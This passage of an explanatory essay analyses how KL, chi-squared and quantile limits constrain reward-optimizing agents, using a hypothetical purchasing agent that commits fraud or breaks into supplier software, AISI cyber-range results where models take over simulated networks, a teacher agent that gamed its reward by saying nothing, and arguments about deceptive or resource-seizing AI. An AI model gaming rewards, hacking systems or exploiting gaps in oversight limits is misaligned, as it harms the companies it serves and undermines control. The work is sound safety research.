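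To find out which case applies to language models, they tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but an outlier in Starling's scores on random tokens made one plot ambiguous.

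They also searched for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The average reward would rise by only 0.026. For these models, then, training seems unlikely to lead to catastrophic Goodhart. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

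This doesn't explain why policies trained against reward models get worse with too much optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors and true value aren't independent. They also warn that future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, such as financial returns, which are the kind of reward the purchasing agent receives.

One fix is to bound the reward. The company could stop counting savings above an order's list price, which would remove the billion-dollar errors with little downside. But in stock trading, huge gains and losses are real, and a bounded reward would teach an agent to ignore them.

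### Chi-squared limits

Another fix is to measure distance with the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of the probability ratio itself, again over the new policy's actions, minus one. It therefore penalizes a large increase in a rare action's probability far more than KL does.

A KL limit bounds the geometric average of the ratio, a chi-squared limit bounds its ordinary average, and a probability-ratio cap bounds its largest value. Ten nats of KL corresponds to a geometric average of about 22,000. The third column below sets all three bounds at that figure and applies them to a one-in-a-million event. The last column compares agents in the chair example that save about the same amount ($2,700 to $2,800 an order).

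| Limit | Bounds expected harm if | Largest probability of a one-in-a-million event | Fraud in the chair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | harm is light-tailed | 76% | 27% |
| Chi-squared | average squared harm is finite | 15% | 13% |
| Ratio cap | average harm is finite | 2.2% | 10% |

A chi-squared limit closes the loophole in the accounting example, because adding $10,000 to the average score would take a chi-squared divergence of at least 133, whatever size of error the agent targeted. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a similar result for Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and a close relative of chi-squared. A fixed limit on any member stricter than KL bounds the proxy reward, for a class of rewards that includes some heavy-tailed ones. If the tails are so heavy that the average squared harm is infinite, a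 chi-squared limit gives no bound either.

The best policy under a chi-squared penalty multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that rises linearly with reward, and it never takes actions whose reward falls below some threshold. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a KL penalty, under which the factor rises exponentially. If the range of possible rewards is ten times the penalty coefficient β, the chi-squared policy makes no action more than about ten times as likely, whereas the KL policy can make an action up to 22,000 times as likely.

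The analysis depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base policy already gives to good answers. Best-of-n needs enough draws to find a good answer, but each extra draw also adds a chance of finding one that the reward model overrates. Past some number of draws, this risk outweighs the benefit of drawing more. The proposed alternative samples from the chi-squared policy and has a guaranteed level of performance that further draws don't reduce.

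Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics problems with a small model, Phi-3-Mini. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the reward model that worked best, best-of-n did slightly better (13.1% against 12.4%). Many of the differences across tasks weren't statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the chi-squared method, because they chose its best β and left best-of-n untuned.

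A chi-squared limit gives up gains when the reward is reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, drew up to 1,024 answers per question and found that the chi-squared method stopped improving early, while best-of-n improved and then got worse. Their method estimates the shape of the reward distribution for each question and uses that estimate to choose a rule between KL and chi-squared. It reached higher peaks than chi-squared without best-of-n's later decline. The estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 draws.

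Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared limit from a different starting point. They call a score a proxy only if it correlates with true reward across the base policy's behaviour. With correlation r, and with rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence))

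At r = 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 4, this guarantees an improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than 0.87 standard deviations. The guarantee doesn't apply to the purchasing agent, because money saved and true value (savings minus hidden cost) have a correlation of about −0.18 across the human buyers' orders. The correlation is negative because the rare frauds save the most money but have hidden costs far larger than those savings.

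In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the choice between KL and chi-squared divergence often mattered less than which distributions they compared. Language-model training usually compares the probabilities of actions in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared how often each policy reaches each situation and acts in a given way there. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. With either divergence, limits on action probabilities failed to beat the base policy, while limits on the situations reached cut its losses by about a third. In language-model training, where the two comparisons are equivalent, the true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared limit and 16.81 with a KL limit, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no limit.

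Another approach is to correct the reward instead of changing the distance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores where it might otherwise overestimate. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic model did better without one. This suggests that the penalty had mostly been making up for overestimates.

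## Recalculate the risk when the base policy improves

The same limit permits more harm once the base policy gets better at causing it, so anyone who relies on the limit has to recalculate the risk for each new base policy.

### The same limits with three base policies

Suppose an AI purchasing agent could break into a supplier's pricing software and set its own prices. Human buyers do this in perhaps one order in a billion. A model trained on a lot of software might do it in one order in a million, and a stronger model in one in a thousand. The table gives the highest probability of a break-in that each limit allows.

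| Break-ins under the base policy | Most allowed at q = 0.01 | Most allowed at 5 nats of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 27% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 41% |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in 10 | 80% |

Under the quantile limit, the ceiling rises in proportion to the base probability, increasing a millionfold from the top row to the bottom. The KL ceiling only triples, but this is not an advantage, because it already allowed break-ins in more than a quarter of orders when the human buyers almost never managed one. The quantile limit stops restricting break-ins altogether once their probability under the base policy reaches 1%, and the KL limit does so at 0.67%.

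These figures are upper bounds, so the actual risk may be lower. A quantilizer reaches its upper bound only if every break-in ranks in the top 1% of actions by money saved. If break-ins are equally common inside and outside that top 1%, it breaks in as often as the base policy does. If none rank in the top 1%, it never breaks in. A KL-limited agent reaches its upper bound only if it uses its whole KL budget to make break-ins more likely.

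With a KL penalty instead of a budget, a stronger base policy lowers the reward needed to make a harmful action worthwhile. Suppose β is $1,000 per nat and, for simplicity, all other orders save the same amount. If the base probability of a break-in is one in a billion, the agent chooses a break-in half the time only if it saves about $20,700 more than an ordinary order. The extra savings needed fall to about $13,800 at a base probability of one in a million and $6,900 at one in a thousand.

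Such large increases in the base probability are plausible for harms that take many steps. If a break-in takes 32 steps in a row, each with the same independent chance of success, then a 52% success rate per step gives the whole break-in about a one in a billion chance of succeeding. That chance rises to about one in a million at 65% per step, about one in a thousand at 81%, and 30% at just over 96%.

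That arithmetic applies only to attempts. How often a base policy causes a harm depends on how often it attempts it, deliberately or by accident, and how often those attempts succeed. More skill raises the success rate, but a more skilled base policy could also make fewer attempts.

### How often harm happens and how much it costs

A more capable base policy may also do more damage each time something goes wrong. For example, the purchasing agent could have one of three base policies, each harmless except for one kind of costly error.

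| Base policy | Error rate | Cost of an error | Expected harm per task | Most allowed at q = 0.01 | Most allowed at 5 nats of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 | $100 | $6,200 |
| B | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 | $10,000 | $4.9 million |
| C | 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $1 | $100 | $3.5 million |

Base B makes a tenth as many errors as base A, but each error costs a thousand times as much, so the quantile limit permits a hundred times as much harm. Base C's errors cost as much as B's but occur a thousandth as often as A's, so the ceiling is $100, the same as for A. Under a quantile limit, a more capable base policy raises the permitted harm only if the cost of an error grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

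This doesn't work for a KL limit, because the ceiling it puts on the probability of an error barely falls as errors become rarer. With a 5-nat budget, moving from A to C raises the permitted harm nearly 600-fold, even though the two base policies cause the same expected harm on their own. Rarer errors in the new model therefore do little to justify keeping the same KL limit.

Even under the quantile limit, A and C may not be equally acceptable. At its ceiling, an agent built on A makes an error in 1% of tasks, so over 1,000 tasks the company pays roughly $100,000. With C, the company most likely pays nothing, but it has a 1% chance of losing $10 million. A company with $5 million in the bank could cover the $100,000 but not the $10 million loss.

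It is also hard to tell B from C by watching them. If an auditor checks 100,000 of B's tasks, the expected number of errors is one, but the auditor will see none in 37% of such audits. The auditor could then easily mistake B for C, although the harm that the quantile limit permits differs by a factor of 100 between them. *Embedded Agency* lists how to estimate the base policy's expected error as one of quantilization's open questions.

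### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyberattack tests provide unusually direct measurements of how quickly a model's chance of completing a harmful task can change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

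AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

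Suppose someone applies best-of-10 to the first checkpoint, using a score that ranks completed attacks highest. If the attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds about 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97. The KL divergence is at most 1.4 nats by the usual formula. With the newer checkpoint, four attempts reach 97%, and the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats. But if a weaker model had a one-in-a-million chance of completing the attack, best-of-10 would only raise it to one in 100,000.

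A KL limit of about 1.2 nats, or a quantile limit of 0.3, already permits the first checkpoint to succeed every time on this task. Both would look strict compared with the limits developers have used for language models, some of which are as high as 10 nats.

The 97% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If attempts tend to fail for the same reason, extra attempts help less. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains signs of this. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If every attempt stalls at the same step, choosing the best of ten doesn't get any further. On a real network, an attacker also can't try ten attacks and keep only the best, because the first may alert the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alerts.

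Ten attempts per checkpoint is also a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally skilled and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would still have at least six of the nine successes by chance in nearly a fifth of cases. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI points out that big jumps in capability don't always require a new model release, so a company that recalculates its risk only when it releases a new model could miss such a jump.

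A larger token budget can also raise the base probability of a harm, even when the model stays the same. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that point.

AISI told the models to attack, so its results measure how often attempts succeed, not how often an agent would attempt an attack on its own. Suppose a purchasing agent built on the first checkpoint attempted a similar attack in one order out of 100,000. The base probability of a takeover would be 3 in a million, and a quantile limit of 0.01 would permit it in 0.03% of orders. The newer checkpoint's success rate would raise this to 0.06% if the agent attempted attacks equally often, while halving the attempt rate would cancel the increase.

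### When the base policy succeeds every time

A later test found a much larger difference between models. The test network, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur's Hindustan Times article *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

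Twelve successes out of twelve are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. But if the true rate is close to 100%, selection can hardly raise it. A relative limit can't restrain a harm that the base policy already causes this reliably, so even an agent with zero KL divergence from GPT-6.2 Astra would complete this attack almost every time someone assigned it the task.

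The test made the attack easier in some ways. AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services from the start, and that no security team was responding to alerts. But the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the price of repeated attempts wouldn't discourage many attackers.

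Averages across tasks can hide which abilities improved. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on short challenges. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

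These tests differ from AISI's, so the comparison is loose, but modest gains on short tasks accompanied a jump from no successes to all successes on a long one, which roughly fits the 32-step arithmetic. Evasion results stayed flat, so attacks that depend on going unnoticed may not have become much more likely. An overall capability score would not have shown either the jump or the flat evasion result, so it makes sense to estimate the new base probability separately for each kind of harm.

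### Why the same selection achieves more with better options

We can measure selection in bits. A quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, which is 3.3 bits at q = 0.1 and 6.6 bits at q = 0.01.

To see why, suppose we number a list of plans drawn at random from the base policy. With q = 0.01, about one plan in 100 is in the best hundredth. An optimizer that could send us only a number from 1 to 100, which takes 6.6 bits, could therefore usually point us to a plan about as good as the quantilizer's. A few more bits would allow a longer list and make this almost certain.

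Conversely, an optimizer with n bits of output can send at most 2ⁿ different messages, so it chooses among at most 2ⁿ plans. If the base policy gives the best of those plans a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ, a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ will choose that plan or one that scores at least as well.

Picking one plan from a list of 100 takes about 6.6 bits, but the harm that choice can cause depends on the base policy, which generates the list. If the base policy types at random, 6.6 bits select the best of 100 random strings. If it imitates human buyers, the same bits select one of the better plans out of 100 that a buyer might have thought of. If it is a model that can analyze the supplier's pricing software, one of the 100 plans might be a working exploit, and 6.6 bits would be enough to select it.

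For example, suppose the exploit is a particular 20-character command. If the base policy chose each character at random from 26 letters and a space, selecting that command would take about 95 bits. If the base policy writes the command in one order out of a thousand, selecting it takes about 10 bits.

The equivalence between a quantilizer and an optimizer with restricted output assumes that the base policy gives every n-bit plan a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. Human buyers don't fit this assumption, because they very rarely defraud a supplier even though a plan to do so fits into one short sentence. This weakens the objection that quantilization must be inadequate because it only restricts an AI's output, an old safety proposal that many people consider inadequate. A quantilizer's protection comes from the gap between how easy a harm is to describe and how rarely the base policy causes it,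 so the protection weakens if the base policy causes the harm more readily.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) is related work on how a better starting model helps developers. It studies the coverage coefficient, which is the largest factor by which the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of any answer, compared with the base policy. Informally, the coefficient is the number of answers a developer must draw from the base policy before a high-reward one turns up by chance. In the chair example it is 27, the factor by which the probability of fraud rises.

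For a simple class of policies, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns by sampling from the model needs at least about that many draws, unless the KL penalty is strong enough to make the task easier. The coefficient is low when the base policy already gives good answers a reasonable probability, so developers can reach those answers with less computation.

The definition is meant for useful answers, such as correct proofs, but it refers only to reward. If the proxy reward favours a harmful answer, a base policy that produces that answer more often also makes it easier to reach. A quantile limit caps this same ratio, so a limit that ruled out the reward-seeking policy with the old base policy may allow it with the new one.

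### Rarer actions and more capable simulated people

Jermyn describes two dangers in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. As q gets smaller, a quantilizer chooses actions that are rarer under the base policy, and its guarantee gets weaker. It may also choose the actions of more capable people simulated by the generative model.

Jermyn gives the example of asking a model to write as a good and extremely capable biologist. The model might describe a very useful technology that also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. If we draw many answers and keep the best, the model might simulate a biologist more brilliant than anyone alive, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist.

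Lowering q increases both dangers, but the second can also increase while q stays the same. This can happen when the company switches to a larger model or only edits the prompt. If the prompt used to describe an ordinary buyer and now describes the best negotiator in the world, the base policy has changed, even though the model and the limit haven't. So prompt changes are also a reason to recalculate the risk.

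Jermyn also argues that quantilizing takes a lot of computing power to get better results. Gaining 6.6 bits of selection (q = 0.01) takes about 100 draws, and gaining twice as many bits takes about 10,000. Using a bigger model, or training one for longer, is probably a better use of the same computing power. If so, developers who want more capable systems will mostly improve the base policy and leave q alone, and a fixed relative limit doesn't account for that kind of change.

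A commenter on the post replied that training a second model on the selected answers might avoid much of the cost. The commenter also thought that the loss of safety from selection was fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the base policy was already unsafe. That seems right for a base policy like B, whose expected harm is already $100 a task. It is less convincing for a harm that has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, because selection can turn that negligible risk into a serious one.

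### When a better base policy makes the limit safer

The expected harm from a base policy is the product of three things: how often it attempts something harmful, how often the attempt succeeds, and how much damage a success does. Under a quantile limit, the ceiling on expected harm is proportional to this product. If a new base policy attempts fraud a tenth as often, succeeds four times as often and does twice the damage, the product is 0.8 times the old one, so the permitted harm falls by a fifth. A much more capable base policy can therefore make the limit safer, if it also attempts harm sufficiently less often.

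The harm can also fall when a better base policy finds honest actions that score higher than the harmful ones. Suppose the new model learns to combine orders from several departments, which saves $6,000 with no hidden cost, and does this in 10% of all orders, in cases where the human buyers would have paid list price. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 now always combines orders and never commits fraud. With a KL penalty of $1,000 per nat, fraud falls from 27% of orders to about 3%. The quantile limit still permits fraud in up to 10% of orders, because the base policy still commits fraud in 1% of them, but combining orders now scores higher than fraud.

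A better base policy may also need less selection to do a job well. Suppose it takes bids from approved suppliers in 94% of orders and otherwise behaves as badly as the human buyers did, with 5% of orders going to the unchecked seller and 1% involving fraud. The amount of fraud then depends on how the company has set its limit.

| Limit | Fraud with the human buyers as base policy | Fraud with the new base policy |
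|---|---|---|
| Quantile limit, q = 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| KL penalty, β = $1,000 per nat | 27% | 16% |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 27% | 34% |

The quantilizer commits as much fraud as before, because the top tenth of actions hasn't changed. Under the KL penalty, the agent has less to gain by departing from a base policy that already saves $2,080 an order, so it diverges by only a third of a nat. Under a fixed KL budget of one nat, the agent no longer has to use part of the budget to move from list prices to bids, so it can use more of it on fraud.

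To benefit from the better base policy under a quantile limit, the company has to raise q. Suppose it needs to save $2,000 an order on average. With the human buyers as the base policy, it needs q = 0.38, and the expected hidden cost is about $1,120 an order. The new base policy saves enough at q = 1, where the agent copies it and the expected hidden cost is $425.

KL limits have one more exception, which is that a fixed limit becomes much tighter when the new base policy is much more confident. Suppose human buyers offer a supplier $100 on average, and their offers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10. Moving the average offer by $10 produces a KL divergence of half a nat. If a new base policy makes nearly the same offer every time, with a standard deviation of $1, the same move produces a divergence of 50 nats, because the divergence grows with the square of the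 ratio of the shift to the standard deviation.

That is good for safety if the base policy is confident and right. But in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that base policies can also be confident without good reason. They trained neural networks to imitate expert demonstrations in simulated tasks such as opening a door with a robotic hand. In situations unlike those in the demonstrations, where the networks should have been least certain, the spread of their predicted actions shrank towards zero.

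The KL penalty then pulled the agents strongly towards poor guesses, and training became slow and unstable. Setting a minimum spread would keep the penalty from growing without limit, but Rudner and colleagues argue that the agent would still learn poorly, because the base policy needs to become less certain as situations become less familiar. They got much better results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain farther from its data.

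A purchasing agent could have the same problem if it learned from orders for office chairs and then had to buy laboratory chemicals. An overconfident base policy might keep choosing the cheapest seller, as it did for chairs, and a tight KL limit would make it harder for the agent to learn to check the seller's safety record.

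## Check whether the base policy can be trusted as the starting point

The company in our example trusts its human buyers, but its base policy will usually be a model that predicts what those buyers would do, or one that developers have already trained to earn a reward. A guarantee relative to either model isn't a guarantee relative to the buyers.

### The people, the model and the trained agent

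Suppose the human buyers would never break into a supplier's pricing software. If the company could sample orders from the buyers themselves, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would never break in either. But a model trained on a finite number of their orders can't rule out break-ins. If the model gives break-ins a probability of one in 1,000, the same quantilizer may break in on one order in ten.

A model already trained with reinforcement learning can behave less like the buyers, since training has moved it towards a proxy reward. The KL-limited agent in the chair example commits fraud in 27% of orders. If the company makes that agent its new base policy, a quantile limit of 0.1 permits fraud in every order. Cohen and colleagues describe the base policies of leading language models as purely predictive, but the recipe in *Scaling Up RL* is an exception because it periodically replaces the base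 policy.

### Two short distances and an infinite one

Training a predictive model on people's behaviour keeps the KL divergence of the people from the model small. This divergence is an average over the actions people take, so it heavily penalizes a model for giving a low probability to something people often do, but barely penalizes it for putting a little probability on things they never do. A KL limit then keeps the agent close to the model, and we might hope that this also keeps the agent close to the people.

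Ordinary distances satisfy the triangle inequality, but KL divergence doesn't. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. In a purchasing version of it, suppose the people never break in, the model breaks in on 1% of orders, and the agent copies the model exactly.

| Divergence | Size |
|---|---|
| People from model | ln(1/0.99) = 0.01 nats |
| Agent from model | 0 nats |
| Agent from people | infinite |

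A more accurate model wouldn't change the last row. If the model broke in only once in a billion orders, the people would be a billionth of a nat from the model, but the agent would still be infinitely far from the people. An agent that breaks in that rarely is hardly a disaster, but an optimizer can find these small probabilities and raise them.

### How a cautious predictor leaves room for a maximizer

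Cohen and colleagues study what happens when the base policy is an ideal predictor. Such a predictor averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how people choose their actions, weighting each by its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted so far. In the version they use, called Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all the computer programs that could generate the behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

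Suppose the company is about to place its first order in a new currency. We can take any hypothesis about the buyers and write a variant that makes the same predictions until that order, then predicts that they will maximize money saved. If the variant needs Δ extra bits of code, it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

Past orders can't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predicted them identically. The same is true of every other hypothesis and its variant. So when the new currency arrives, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight is on buyers who suddenly become maximizers. An agent that becomes a maximizer therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

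Theorem 1 in the paper makes this exact. Take any event E that has never happened before, and any target v below the highest value the agent could achieve. Once E happens, some policy π achieves more than v with

KL(π‖ξ) < (K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d) × ln 2

Here ξ is the predictor, U is the proxy reward, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The term vξ is the target multiplied by the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for searching through plans and a few other routines. (The paper prints the bound with the sum divided by log 2, which makes it about twice as large in nats, but its proof supports the smaller figure.)

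The bound does not depend on how honest the people are, and it covers everything the agent does after E, however long it goes on. An agent with a KL budget for its whole lifetime can therefore imitate the base policy until something unprecedented happens, and use the budget then.

The length of the code determines whether this defeats a particular limit. If the whole sum came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. This is far above the 10 or 20 nats that developers might allow for one answer, so the theorem doesn't show that a lifetime budget of 10 nats would fail. But over 10,000 orders, 693 nats is only 0.07 nats per order, which would look very strict to anyone checking one order at a time.

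Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is a sign of trouble. For example, the purchasing agent might be most certain of a perfect score if it took control of the software that records its savings.

They don't blame KL divergence in particular, and they show that total variation distance, a common alternative, is worse. It measures how much probability a policy has moved from some actions to others. With a limit of 10%, the agent could move ten percentage points of probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the human buyers never take it. The limit would allow this even with a perfectly trustworthy base policy. A KL limit prevents it by ruling out any action that has zero probability under the base policy.

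### Why more data barely raises the safe limit

A predictor trained on more orders matches the buyers more closely, but that may not justify a looser KL limit. In Theorem 1, more data matters only through K(E), the complexity of the unprecedented event. The simplest event that hasn't happened yet should take longer to describe after a million orders than after a hundred.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of orders. An event can be as simple as the arrival of a particular order number, and there is always a later number with a very short description, such as a one followed by a hundred zeros.

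The result doesn't establish how soon the next simple event will come, and the agent may never place that many orders. But the paper points out that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. If the paper is right, improving the base policy with more data gives a company little reason to loosen its KL limit.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

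To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's replies and also served as the base policy. A second model rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

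They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a good value. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they built a network that couldn't exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

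With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it spent almost its whole budget trying to force the silence, with only moderate success.

Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several empty turns, the base model predicts more of them, so the agent adds very little KL divergence by staying silent.

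Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table shows which teacher it preferred on each question and how often.

| Comparison | Better | More complex and unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent or base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent or base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent or 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

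The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the average KL divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the teacher should have behaved more normally if the limit per token were what mattered. The researchers advise developers to track total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

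They also argue that the agent was further from real people than from the base model. Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that in even one of 22,000 real teaching conversations, a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." This seems reasonable, but it is a guess about the training data.

The experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple. Cohen and colleagues also say that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to show the predicted failure in full, and that Solomonoff induction is not a realistic algorithm. Because the experiment has no agent limited relative to real people, we can't tell how much of the damage came from imperfect prediction and how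 much from a reward function that gives silence half the maximum score.

When Cohen, Hutter and colleagues shared the paper on LessWrong, one commenter questioned whether imitation is the weak point. The commenter argued that an agent that can work out what earns reward in a new situation can probably also work out what normal behaviour would be there. Another replied that reward generalizes further. For example, people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves.

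A third commenter suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales. The silent teacher looks only slightly unusual token by token, but a summary of the conversation would look very strange. For the purchasing agent, this might mean checking a month's orders as well as each email. The commenter noted that somebody would have to test whether summaries of unusual behaviour do get a low probability.

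### When the prompt does the selecting

A company can also move away from its trusted people before it applies any limit, simply by asking the model for exceptional work.

Suppose the company prompts a model of the human buyers to write an order that saves at least $3,000. If the model predicts perfectly, its orders will be like the 6% of the buyers' orders that save this much. One in six of those involves fraud, compared with one in a hundred overall. The company then applies a quantile limit of 0.1 to the prompted model. The best tenth of the model's orders are all fraudulent, so the agent commits fraud every time. An auditor who compares the agent with the prompted model will find that fraud is six times as common, which is within the tenfold cap, but it is a hundred times as common as among the buyers.

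If a fraction s of the base policy's behaviour fits a description, asking for behaviour that fits it can make an action up to 1/s times as likely. This is the same cap as a quantile limit with q = s.

*RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) applies this to language models such as GPT-3, treating a prompted model as a quantilizer whose q is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. That probability is tiny for any long prompt, so the guarantee is very weak. But the model isn't necessarily dangerous, because most of what makes a particular prompt improbable is harmless detail, like the colour of the chairs. Words that specify rare results, such as "the best negotiator in the world", deserve more suspicion because they select for whatever produces those results.

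Asking for good character as well may not cancel the effect. Jermyn notes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a prompt that begins by telling the model it is a good person would also fit someone who wrongly believes they are good.

### Deceptive characters inside a predictive model

Prompting a language model for exceptionally good work can also lead it to imitate an author who isn't human. The model learns to continue fiction about treacherous machines and text that AI systems wrote, so it can imitate the deceptive AI in Jermyn's biologist example.

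Here is an invented example of how this might happen. Suppose one text in a million comes from a deceptive AI character and people wrote the rest. The AI character achieves record savings half the time, and a person does so one time in a million. If we ask for record savings, the probability that the author is the deceptive AI rises from one in a million to about one in three. If the prompt also says that an AI purchasing system is writing, the human authors who made deception rare become even less relevant. A proxy reward can select such a character in the same way, without any special prompt.

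A commenter on the post proposed improving the model gradually by training it on its own outputs, so that the standard it has learned for ordinary good work slowly rises. Jermyn thought this was somewhat better than asking for superhuman work directly, but wasn't reassured, because there may be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous AI.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people, without any of this selection, would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. An imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor imitation, and training strongly penalizes poor imitations.

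Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view, several of which involve an agent that arises inside the predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argues that good prediction requires a subroutine that decides what to think about, and that this subroutine might seize resources in the outside world to achieve its goal of accurate prediction. They reply that nothing the subroutine does has ever had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ends. The simplest model that fits this experience is that its actions affect only the computation, so it would have no reason to try to affect anything else.

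Paul Christiano offers another argument, which he considers only possibly correct. A predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert a well-timed "mistake" to take control of our world. Cohen and Hutter respond that the same data has a simpler explanation without the beings, because the beings would have to choose our world from some set of possible worlds, and the predictor could consider that set directly.

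Their conclusion is compatible with Theorem 1, which is about an optimizer that uses a predictor as its base policy, not the predictor alone. Their argument also covers only the risk of extinction from imitating people, so the purchasing company can take little reassurance from it about fraud, which people commit often, or about imitating text that AI systems wrote.

### An imitator that asks for help

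Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of base policy, a pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its reasonably plausible hypotheses about people gives it, rather than averaging the hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person what to do.

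Suppose there are two equally plausible hypotheses about how the buyers would handle an order in the new currency.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Ordinary predictor | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
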